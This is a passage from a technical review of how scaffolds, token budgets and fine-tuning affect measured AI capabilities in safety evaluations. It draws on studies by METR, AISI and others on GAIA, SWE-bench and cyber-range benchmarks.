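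METR thought its measured gains might be too large because it had picked tasks of suitable difficulty for these agents, and in some cases had kept a task family only if a GPT-4 Turbo agent could solve part of it. It had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the 5% was probably too low. But the gains might also be too small, because the tasks were not particularly dangerous. OpenAI had presumably tuned GPT-4 for ordinary work, and skills more relevant to a real threat could have more room for easy improvement. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's paid service, without access to the weights, and it left out obvious techniques such as training the model on human demonstrations. It expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

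### Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

The models in METR's study are now several generations old. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) makes a similar comparison with newer ones. GAIA is a set of questions that require a general assistant to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest of three levels, and 86 from Level 2.

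The simplest of the three scaffolds was ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. The Planner-Actor-Rater scaffold gave one model three roles. The planner listed the next steps, the actor carried them out with tools, and the rater accepted the answer or sent it back with a reason. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model wrote a complete plan without tools and then followed it from a fresh prompt.

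Five models attempted every question three times in each scaffold, for a total of 6,255 planned runs, of which 5,907 finished without a technical error. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at Level 2, excluding the runs that a software defect ended early. The last two columns give the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold, first with those runs counted as wrong answers and then with them excluded.

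| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap, defect runs counted as wrong | Gap, defect runs excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 6 | 6 |

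The most complex scaffold was not always the best, and a scaffold that helped one model could hurt another. Planner-then-executor gave Gemini its highest score and Haiku its lowest. The better scaffolds' accuracy did not come simply from using more computation. At Level 2, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls and about 4,800 output tokens per attempt across the five models, while planner-then-executor averaged about 6 calls and 2,900 tokens.

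Before collecting data, Starace registered a prediction that the strongest models would depend least on the scaffold, since a capable model should need less help. A statistical test confirmed that scaffold effects differ between models, but among Anthropic's models at Level 2, the strongest had the largest gap. The prediction held at Level 1 with the defect runs excluded, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. GPT-5.5 also had small gaps at both levels. Starace concludes that the elicitation gap "is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve".

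Three features of the experiment make the 28-point figure hard to interpret, and the software defect affects it most directly. Partway through the study, Anthropic's service began to return an error code that Anthropic's own published software could not read. This ended 314 runs, all of them with Anthropic models in the two planning scaffolds. ReAct was unaffected because it had a different web tool. Counting the failed runs as wrong answers therefore lowered only the planning scaffolds' scores. Excluding those runs widened the gap for Opus from 14 points to 28.

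For Opus with Planner-Actor-Rater, the defect ended 43 of 258 attempts. The gap is 14 points if all 43 would have failed anyway, and about 31 if all would have succeeded. The figure of 28 is correct only if they would have succeeded about as often as the other attempts. But the error tended to occur in long runs, after the scaffold had dropped earlier web addresses from the model's input to save space. Long runs are probably harder, so the true gap is likely to be somewhat below 28.

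The scaffolds also had different tools. The two planning scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. ReAct had neither, and used a web browser that the model had to operate page by page. The 28-point gap is a comparison with ReAct, so it mixes the effect of planning with the effect of better tools. The two planning scaffolds had the same tools as each other, and the Level 2 gap between them is about 1 point for Opus and about 3 for Sonnet, both well within chance, but still 26 points for Haiku. This is the cleanest comparison in the study, and for the Anthropic models it fits the prediction that Starace reports as a failure. Gemini, which is also a strong model, fits the prediction less well. It did 11 points better with planner-then-executor, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

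Finally, Starace switched reasoning off for every model, contrary to his registered plan, because its cost was unpredictable. These models normally write out a long chain of reasoning before they act. A scaffold that makes a model plan first may partly replace that missing reasoning, in which case the gaps would be smaller in ordinary use. The study cannot show whether this happened.

*Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. Whether stronger models were less sensitive to the scaffold depended on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 0.8, models with higher average scores varied much less between scaffolds (a correlation of −0.73). When only full marks counted, the relationship almost disappeared (a correlation of +0.16). Dangerous-capability tests differ in how much partial success matters, so it would be unwise to assume that a stronger model needs less careful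 elicitation.

### A simple scaffold against the best public one

The size of the elicitation gap also affects forecasts of when models will reach a given level of capability. *Forecasting frontier language model agent capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models with a deliberately simple scaffold. It had a command line, Python and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and two million tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% with this scaffold. The best public entry known to use the same model fixed 62.2%.

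This was not a controlled experiment, because the public entry used more inference compute, had separate stages designed for this benchmark (such as finding the bug, writing test cases and retrying), and was the best of many attempts by different teams. The comparison is arguably still the right one for safety purposes, since the best set-up anyone finds is the one that matters.

Pimpale and colleagues then made two forecasts. They fitted a straight line relating a model's release date to its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, and an S-shaped curve relating that rating to the benchmark score. The low-elicitation forecast used only results from the simple scaffold, and the high-elicitation forecast added results from the public leaderboard. For January 2026, the low-elicitation forecast was 54% and the high-elicitation forecast was 87%. The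 high-elicitation forecast reached 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027, and the low-elicitation forecast reached it in January 2028. On this estimate, better scaffolds were equivalent to about 22 months of progress in models.

On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, the forecasts for January 2026 were much closer, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues think this is because far less effort had gone into eliciting good performance on Cybench. If so, a measured gap can be small because few people have tried to widen it. Tests of dangerous capabilities usually attract less public effort than SWE-bench, so they may understate the gap for the same reason.

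Later results on SWE-bench Verified fell between the two forecasts. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects scores for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The model fixed 76.8% of the bugs with mini-SWE-agent (a minimal scaffold), 77.6% with the more elaborate OpenHands, and 80.9% in Anthropic's report. The score with mini-SWE-agent was more than 20 points above the low-elicitation forecast.

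The gap between a simple scaffold and the best reported result had thus shrunk from 29 points to 4. This is partly because scores near the top leave less room for a gap. But the best scaffold also removed a smaller share of the simple scaffold's failures, about 18% for Opus 4.5 compared with about 44% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers now train models to work as coding agents, so the models may be able to do much of what used to require an elaborate scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* finds that a scaffold's complexity does not predict how well it works, and that a model with a few well-chosen tools performs nearly as well as one with a full framework.

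The gap persists in some comparisons. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a separate coding benchmark, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. But METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no detectable advantage in time horizon for Claude Code with Opus 4.5, or for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, over METR's default scaffolds, one of which is a plain ReAct loop. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The two comparisons used different tasks as well as different baseline scaffolds.

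### Whether the METR and GAIA results conflict

METR's 8 points in 2024 and Starace's 28 differ mostly because they were measured from different baselines. METR measured how much it could improve on a scaffold it had already built with some care. Starace took three scaffolds and subtracted the worst score from the best. METR also ran two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct, and both did noticeably worse than its own basic agent with the same model. If METR had subtracted its worst scaffold's score from its best, its figure would have been larger than 8.

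Subtracting the worst score from the best also inflates small gaps, because the result cannot be negative and luck tends to push it upwards. Given Starace's published error margins for GPT-5.5 at Level 2, three equally good scaffolds would typically show a gap of about 4 points. The actual gap was 6 points, and chance could explain the difference between any two of the scaffolds. The same effect contributes little to a gap of 28 points.

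The difference in models might explain some of the disagreement. GPT-4 was a weak agent by current standards, and a weak agent may fail for reasons that no scaffold can fix. Task types do not explain much of the disagreement, since METR drew a fifth of its weighted tasks from the same two levels of GAIA.

METR concluded that dramatic gains over a competent set-up are hard to get. The comparison of Claude Code with METR's own scaffolds supports this, as do the small differences on SWE-bench Verified. But the scaffold can still matter for a well-tuned model. Opus 4.7 is surely better tuned for agency than GPT-4 was in 2023, and it still went from 56% to 84% when its scaffold and tools changed. Together, the two studies suggest that a badly matched scaffold can hide a large part of a model's ability, while improving on a good one has usually brought smaller gains.

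An evaluator cannot tell from a single score whether her scaffold is good. In the GAIA study, Starace ran the default ReAct scaffold from a widely used public library of evaluations, unmodified, rather than a deliberately weak baseline. *OfficePrism* (2026) put ten models through five scaffolds on business tasks. Even the steadiest result moved by 3.5 points from one scaffold to another, and one model's scores ranged from 54% to 71% across ten configurations. Starace recommends running a second scaffold as a cheap check. A large difference shows that the lower score was misleading, but a small difference is weaker evidence because both scaffolds may share the same fault.

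Neither study measured how well models would perform with the best possible scaffold, so even their highest scores are only lower bounds. METR used one team and a limited set of techniques, and Starace did not tune anything for individual models.

### Whether the ranking of models survives

Comparisons between models may be more reliable than absolute scores, which depend so much on the scaffold. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, seems at first to support this. He wanted to save money by running fewer tasks, and he used published results from eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. In one test, he set aside all the agents that used a particular scaffold. He used the remaining agents to choose a subset of tasks and fit a formula, and then used both to predict the full scores of the agents he had set aside.

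The predicted order of the agents was close to the true one, with a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means the same order. The predictions ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly. The predicted scores were much less accurate, with an *R*² of 0.65, meaning they accounted for 65% of the variation in the true scores. On one web-browsing benchmark the *R*² was negative, so guessing the average for every agent would have been more accurate, but the rank correlation was still above 0.90. These figures use the best method of choosing tasks for each benchmark. Averaged over all the methods, the rank correlation falls to 0.87 and the *R*² to 0.50.

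Each agent in the ranking is a combination of a model and a scaffold, and the order of these agents stays stable when someone runs fewer tasks. This doesn't show that models keep their order when the scaffold changes. Seven of the eight benchmarks had only two scaffolds each, which is hardly enough to test that.

Experiments that change the scaffold often find that the ranking of models changes too. On GAIA's Level 2, GPT-5.5 beat Gemini by 7 points with ReAct but lost to it by 4 with planner-then-executor. Opus was far behind both with ReAct and ahead of both with Planner-Actor-Rater, once the defect runs are excluded. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) covers 66 pairings of models and scaffolds and reports that both the ranking of models and the best scaffold for each model depend on the kind of task. It ran each task only once, and tools and budgets varied, so some of these reversals may be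 noise.

Even a perfectly stable ranking would be of limited use for an inability argument, because a capability threshold is an absolute level. Showing that a model is weaker than another does not show that it is below the threshold. Ndzomga says that the method is unsuitable for absolute claims about capability.

### Why measured safety moved so little

Some safety tests measure how a model behaves rather than what it can do. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether their results still hold when the model runs inside a scaffold. Six models answered questions from four benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds. The benchmarks cover social bias, truthfulness, correct refusal of harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's opinions to please them). Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112 after excluding empty and faulty ones.

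On average, a ReAct loop and a scaffold with a second "critic" agent each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. The third scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives each part to a separate model call, and combines the results. It lowered the share of safe answers by an average of 7.3 points.

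The cause appears to be largely the format of the questions. Most were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a question up. The separate calls then answered an open-ended question, and a final call turned their replies into a choice. To see how much format matters, Gringras gave five models the same questions with and without answer options. Removing the options raised the safety score by 4.8 points on the bias test and by 19.6 points on sycophancy, and lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 9.2 points. Adding a scaffold made almost no difference when the format stayed the same. Models gave 772 good answers out of 1,100 in multiple-choice form, both with and without the scaffold. They gave 837 good answers in open-ended form with the scaffold and 843 without it.

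The scaffold in this follow-up gave the whole question to three calls of the model and combined their answers. Because this was not map-reduce, the near-identical scores do not prove that format explains the entire 7.3 points. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while another language model judged the open-ended ones, so part of the format effect may come from the difference in grading. Gringras treats the format effect as a matter of measurement, not as a change in how safe the models are.

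Capability tests have the same weakness. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) scored a group of models under 26 combinations of question format and scoring rule, and four of the models each ranked first under at least one combination. An evaluator who compares a bare model with a scaffolded one therefore needs to check that the scaffold still gives the model the whole question, or she may mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

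Gringras's small average effects are consistent with the large gaps on GAIA. A model needs tools to find a fact on the web or repair a program, but not to avoid flattering a user. The tools in Gringras's ReAct scaffold were a calculator, a text search over the prompt and a scratchpad, and models used them in only about a quarter of the responses with usable records. The result provides little evidence about dangerous capabilities that depend on acting over many steps.

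The averages also combine large changes in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised the score of Llama 4, an open-weight model from Meta, by 18.8. Someone who deploys either model in such a scaffold would learn almost nothing useful from the average. Gringras concludes that evaluators have to test each combination of model and scaffold separately.

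## Experiments that give the same model more computation per task

An experimenter can separate the effect of extra computation from that of the scaffold by keeping the model, scaffold and tasks fixed and changing only the computation allowed per task.

Most of these experiments set the budget in tokens, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. A model keeps no memory between steps, so the scaffold resends the session so far at each step. If that history averages 100,000 tokens, 500 steps use 50 million tokens, only a small part of which the model wrote. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) argues for measuring in tokens rather than hours because clock time also depends on how fast the service runs and how many agents work at once.

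### Reasoning, longer sessions and repeated attempts

An evaluator can give a model more computation by letting it reason for longer before it answers. The model receives no new information while it reasons, so it has to detect its own mistakes.

She can also let it work through a longer session with tools, seeing the result of each action before it chooses the next. A long session eventually fills the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. Scaffolds get around this limit with context compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier work and the scaffold replaces the earlier text with the summary. The session can then run to many times the length of the window, but the model loses whatever the summary leaves out.

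The remaining option is to have the model attempt the task several times from the beginning and keep the best result.

*Interaction Scaling* (2026) compares these options with Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks. Reasoning alone solved 60% with 1,000 tokens and 73% with 5,000. Keeping the best of several attempts solved 80% and 78% with the same budgets, a difference small enough to be noise. A loop in which the model revised its work after feedback solved 58% with 1,000 tokens, 93% with 5,000, and about 98% or more with 20,000. The other two methods levelled off well below 100%. Each task is worth almost 7 percentage points, so the exact figures matter less than the overall pattern.

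### The arithmetic of repetition

A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt has about a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, and more than a 99% chance in 100, by the pass@k formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Someone who can run the model 100 times can therefore be almost certain to get a solution, even when its single-attempt score makes it look nearly incapable of the task.

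The benefit of repeated attempts depends on how reliably a checker can recognise the right answer. Suppose a model answers correctly 5% of the time, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. Each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a right answer that passes and a 4.75% chance (95% × 5%) of producing a wrong answer that passes. The first answer to pass is therefore right only about half the time, and allowing more attempts does not improve those odds. If the checker accepts only one wrong answer in 2,000, the first answer to pass is right about 99% of the time.

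The attempts must also be independent, and attempts by the same model tend to fail on the same tasks. If a model's average success rate is 5% because it has a 50% chance of solving one task in ten and no chance of solving the rest, even a hundred attempts at each task will solve at most 10% of the tasks. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) cites work that uses such differences between tasks to explain the returns to repeated sampling.

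An evaluator therefore needs success rates for individual tasks, and low rates take many runs to measure. If the true success rate is 5% and she runs the task five times, all five runs will fail 77% of the time, and she won't be able to tell the task from one the model can never do.

### AISI's study of seven benchmarks

The broadest experiment on compute budgets comes from AISI. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, dating from May 2025 to March 2026, on five benchmarks. The paper also uses AISI's earlier results on two cyber tests, bringing the total to 12 models.

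In the main experiment, every model ran in the same simple ReAct scaffold with up to 5, 10 or 30 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark. The scaffold compacted sessions that grew past 130,000 tokens, using one generic method for all models. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but a separate model ended the run if it judged at least three answers in a row to be equivalent. Each model attempted each task ten times. The scaffold reported whether each answer was correct in five of those runs and only acknowledged the answer in the other five.

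The table compares the score at each benchmark's usual budget with the score at the highest budget, averaged over the six models. Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from the top of that range.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Highest budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
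| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, since it rests on 12 tasks and varied widely between models.

The small gains on the two software benchmarks depend on the token budget from which they are measured. Terminal-Bench sets a time limit for each task, with a median of 15 minutes and a maximum of 3.3 hours, and the 7.3 million tokens correspond to the maximum. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this research, measures from 1 million tokens instead and reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks by 10 million. An evaluator who stops at 1 million tokens may therefore miss a much larger gain than the table shows.

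Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Letting the model resubmit added 25 points when the scaffold revealed whether its answer was right, and 9 points when it did not. Users don't have an answer key for questions like these, so the 9-point gain is probably closer to what they would get. On software tasks, resubmitting added 16 points with feedback and 13 without, and tests can provide that feedback in ordinary use.

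McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, so even the results without feedback depend on someone being able to recognise a right answer. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

Dividing the same total budget among ten shorter runs raised success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but by only 3 to 6 points on the three benchmarks with tools. On those three, ten short runs overtook one long run only near the highest budget, since each run needs enough tokens to make progress. The three newest models did worse on FrontierMath when their budget was split.

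Part of the HealthBench gain may come from grading errors. A language model grades the answers, and the differences between its scores and those of two stronger graders had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. The split-budget score takes the best of ten runs, and the best of ten noisy grades tends to be too high even when the errors are symmetric. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they go equally in both directions, but that applies to an average, not to the best of ten. The grader for Humanity's Last Exam was much more accurate. It wrongly accepted 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers, which could add at most about half a point over ten attempts.

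### Whether newer models gain more

The newer models usually scored higher than the older ones at the highest budget. They also gained more from each additional token on the cyber tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but there was little or no such trend on the other three benchmarks in this comparison. These are rough correlations, most of them across six models from two companies.

McFadyen and colleagues looked at individual tasks to see where the improvement came from. The main change between generations was that newer models could solve more tasks, which was true on all six benchmarks. A task counted as solvable only if a model solved it in at least two runs. Newer models also solved such tasks more consistently on five benchmarks and used fewer tokens per solution on four. But AISI says that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on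 the benchmark.

A compute budget that was more than enough for safety tests of last year's models may be too small for this year's. If evaluators keep the same cap, the elicitation gap can widen with each generation even if their methods don't get worse.

### Cyber tasks

In March 2026 AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reported their first results with large token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. That would be about six tasks if the set contained 71, the number in the later paper.

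Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so every doubling added about the same number of points. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. A 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points:

*s*(*B*) ≈ 5 + 5.4 × log₂(*B* / 2 million).

At that rate, gaining another 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. The formula can only be approximate, since a score cannot exceed 100%.

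AISI also uses two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a long chain of actions. The larger one, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 and reports gains of up to 59% when the budget rises from 10 million to 100 million tokens. This must be a relative gain, since 59 percentage points would be 19 steps and the best single run completed only 22. For a model that averages 10 steps, a 59% gain would mean about 16 steps.

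The choice of model mattered more than the budget over this period. At 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Later models benefited from both effects. A newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. No model AISI tested completed the range with a budget below 30 million tokens. These networks are small and undefended, so the scores do not measure how a model would perform against a defended network.

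### Human time and tokens

Long tasks seem to need more tokens for a simple reason, which is that they contain more work. AISI compared how long tasks take a skilled person with the fewest tokens any tested model needed to solve them. The comparison covers 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The relationship is a power law:

tokens = *a* × (human time)^*b*, with *b* roughly between 0.7 and 1.0.

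A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if *b* is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if *b* is 0.7.

As a rough guide, AISI says a task that takes a person a minute needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task needs millions and a week-long task needs billions. These numbers rise faster than the formula allows. Even with *b* equal to 1, an hour-long task should need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but AISI's figures suggest a factor closer to 1,000. The detailed analysis is still forthcoming, and AISI says the variation around the trend is large. The method may also understate the exponent, because it uses only solved tasks, which excludes any that need more tokens than the cap allows.

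A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, which biases estimates of a model's time horizon. For one recent model, the time horizon at 80% success on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million.

But models probably also fail on long tasks for reasons other than running out of tokens. If tokens were the only limit, then by the power law, 20 times the budget would let the model complete tasks at least 20 times as long, but its horizon grew only sixfold.

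### Why AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens

AISI still uses the low budget for the series that tracks how fast cyber horizons grow. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this cap understates what models can do but gives two reasons for keeping it. Using the same limit for every model makes results comparable over time, and without the cap, recent models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated.

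The second reason is that, to find the task length at which success falls to 80%, an evaluator needs tasks on which the model succeeds less than 80% of the time. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the cap. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time with the cap, and the sixth every time without it. The cap keeps the suite usable for a little longer, but the proper solution is harder tasks, and AISI is building some.

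The token cap makes the measured time horizon too low. For the most capable current models, AISI estimates a horizon of roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. The 14-hour estimate warrants caution because it is longer than any task in the suite.

The cap also makes the measured growth rate too low. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. This weakens the argument that giving every model the same number of tokens makes their results comparable, because the cap hides more of the newer models' ability. The capped series is still useful as a consistent record, but not as an estimate of what the models can do.

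### Whether the gains level off

In February 2025 it was reasonable to expect that extra inference compute would soon stop helping. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, wrote that many techniques "seem to hit plateaus" that no amount of further compute can exceed, and that a GPT-4-level model might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase. But he also noted that developers were making quick progress on the problem, and that OpenAI's o3 had made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

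His revised version from October 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, says that increasing inference compute tenfold can improve performance as much as increasing pre-training compute 3 to 10 times. It adds, citing a 2023 Epoch AI study, that the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude.

AISI, by contrast, reports "no observed plateau" on its cyber ranges up to 100 million tokens. Ord's evidence mostly concerned older models and individual techniques, while AISI gave recent models tools, compaction and an environment that responds to each action. AISI also says that until November 2025, many models levelled off quickly and extra budget rarely changed the result. Its finding does not cover budgets above 100 million tokens.

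AISI's later work did find plateaus. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as levelled off if its slope over the last doubling of the budget is less than one point per tenfold increase. By this rule, all six models levelled off on HealthBench within the usual budget. Without feedback, five of six levelled off on Humanity's Last Exam, after the usual budget but before the highest. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one. At the highest budget, scores were still rising for all six models on Terminal-Bench and all ten on the shorter cyber tasks.

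Under this rule, a curve can count as "still improving" after a very small gain. With 86 tasks and five runs each, Terminal-Bench has 430 runs per model in each feedback condition. Two extra successes in the last doubling add less than half a point, but that equals about 1.5 points per tenfold increase, which is enough to count as growth. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs, a single late success is enough. So a model whose curve shows no plateau may still have almost nothing left to gain at any budget people would pay for.

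A different kind of limit appears when agents work on problems with no perfect solution, such as making a program run faster. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, gave four agent systems up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 such problems. They compared the agents' progress with that of repeated independent attempts, which has a simple formula. If one side makes *n* attempts and the other makes *m*, every attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the odds are *n* to *m*. On the Elo scale, a rating system from chess in which 400 points mean odds of ten to one, the advantage is

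400 × log₁₀(*n* / *m*).

Ten times as many attempts are therefore always worth 400 points, whatever the task.

The agents kept improving as their token budgets grew. Several at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in budget, because they could build on their earlier work. By the largest budgets, all four were gaining less, and starting again would have been a better use of the tokens. On one packing problem, three parallel sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat one long session by 264 points, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points. In programming contests, the best human competitors kept improving for days and overtook the agents. Better solutions were still available there, so the agents' slowdown came from how they worked.

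An apparent plateau may therefore disappear when an evaluator uses the same number of tokens differently. This agrees with the AISI study, where dividing the budget helped on tool-based tasks only once the budget was large. A plateau is evidence of a limit only for the method that produced it, so an evaluator should at least try a few parallel runs before treating the score as close to the model's limit.

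### What the runs cost

Running a model with a high budget costs little compared with training it. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive run. Irregular set a limit of 1,000 turns, and its average costs ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. For The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 per run.

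The total cost grows because an evaluation needs many tasks and many runs of each. At $10 per run, ten runs on each of 71 tasks cost about $7,100 for one model. That is modest for a government institute or a large developer, but testing a dozen models in several scaffolds at several budgets would cost many times as much.

Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At very low budgets, this cost is high because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI recommends looking for the lowest point to avoid overspending. That is sensible for estimating the average cost of an attack, but it can lead an evaluator to stop too early, because someone who needs to succeed only once, at one hard task, may be willing to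 pay much more than the minimum.

### What a curve shows that one score does not

Instead of a single score, an evaluator can report how the score changes with the budget. She doesn't need a separate experiment for every budget. If she records how many tokens each run had used at its first correct answer, then the score at budget *B* is

*S*(*B*) = the share of runs that reached a correct answer within *B* tokens.

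One set of long runs is enough to plot performance at every budget up to that of the long runs. This assumes that a model with a small budget would work the same way as it does at the start of a long run, which may not be true if the model is told its budget and adjusts its approach to fit.

Plotting a model's score against its token limit helps show whether it failed for lack of ability or lack of tokens. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), a model limited to 115,000 output tokens passed 1 of 48 runs on tasks that required it to build a simulation. It had typically used up its tokens before writing anything. With a limit of 230,000, it passed 32 of 62 runs. It also passed all four runs in which it had the higher limit but its instructions still stated the lower one, so the improvement came from having more tokens, not from being told about them. The score of 1 in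 48 would have been very misleading as evidence that the model couldn't do the tasks.

Two models with the same score can also have different curves. If both solve 20% of tasks with 2 million tokens, one may stay there while the other reaches 45% with 50 million. *MyPCBench* (2026), a test of 184 computer tasks, found that model families differed in the shape of their curves as well as in their scores. Models also differ in how efficiently they use tokens. On the chip-layout benchmark *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with an average of 11 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with about 34 million. Evaluators comparing what users can afford should therefore plot scores against money as well as tokens.

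Plotting scores against money spent also shows who could reach a given score. The left end of the curve represents someone with a few dollars, and the right end a well-funded group. As prices fall, the same budget buys a higher score. In AISI's illustration, halving the price per token would add about five points, with no change to the model or the scaffold. An old test result could then understate what a developer's customers can do, even if nobody has invented a new technique.

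For an inability argument, the useful number is the budget at which the curve reaches the capability threshold. Suppose the threshold in AISI's illustration were a 40% success rate. If the line continued, the model would reach it at about 180 million tokens, even though its 30% score at 50 million tokens appears safely below the threshold. If costs rise in proportion from the $60 maximum, a run that long would cost a little over $200.

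Such an extrapolation could easily be wrong, because the curve might flatten just beyond the tested range or the model might start to solve a new group of tasks. AISI is working on ways to predict high-budget scores from low-budget runs, but it still lists this as an open question. The curve is also a lower bound, since a better scaffold or some fine-tuning could raise it at every budget.

Most published scores lack the information needed to place them on a curve. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that report results on these benchmarks, including developers' announcements, and 42 did not state a token budget.

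## Experiments with small amounts of further training

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike tools, scaffolds and larger token budgets. It can make a model do by default something it used to do rarely, and it can also teach the model things it never learned in pre-training. Experimenters measure the effect by testing the same model before and after a known amount of training. The main difficulty is telling whether training taught the model a new ability or revealed one it already had.

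### How further training changes a model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good responses to a set of prompts by adjusting its weights to make each successive token of those responses more probable. The responses can come from people, or from the model itself if only the answers that pass a check are kept. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes distillation as training a weaker model on a stronger model's responses, with the aim of transferring the stronger model's abilities.

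Reinforcement learning needs no model answers, only a way to score attempts. In the version behind most reasoning models, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to each problem and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A widely used algorithm, GRPO, then calculates an "advantage" for each answer:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *μ*) / *σ*

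Here *R*ᵢ is the answer's reward, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If two of eight answers are right, *μ* is 0.25 and *σ* is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, no answer is better than the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. This kind of training therefore works only if the model already succeeds at least occasionally.

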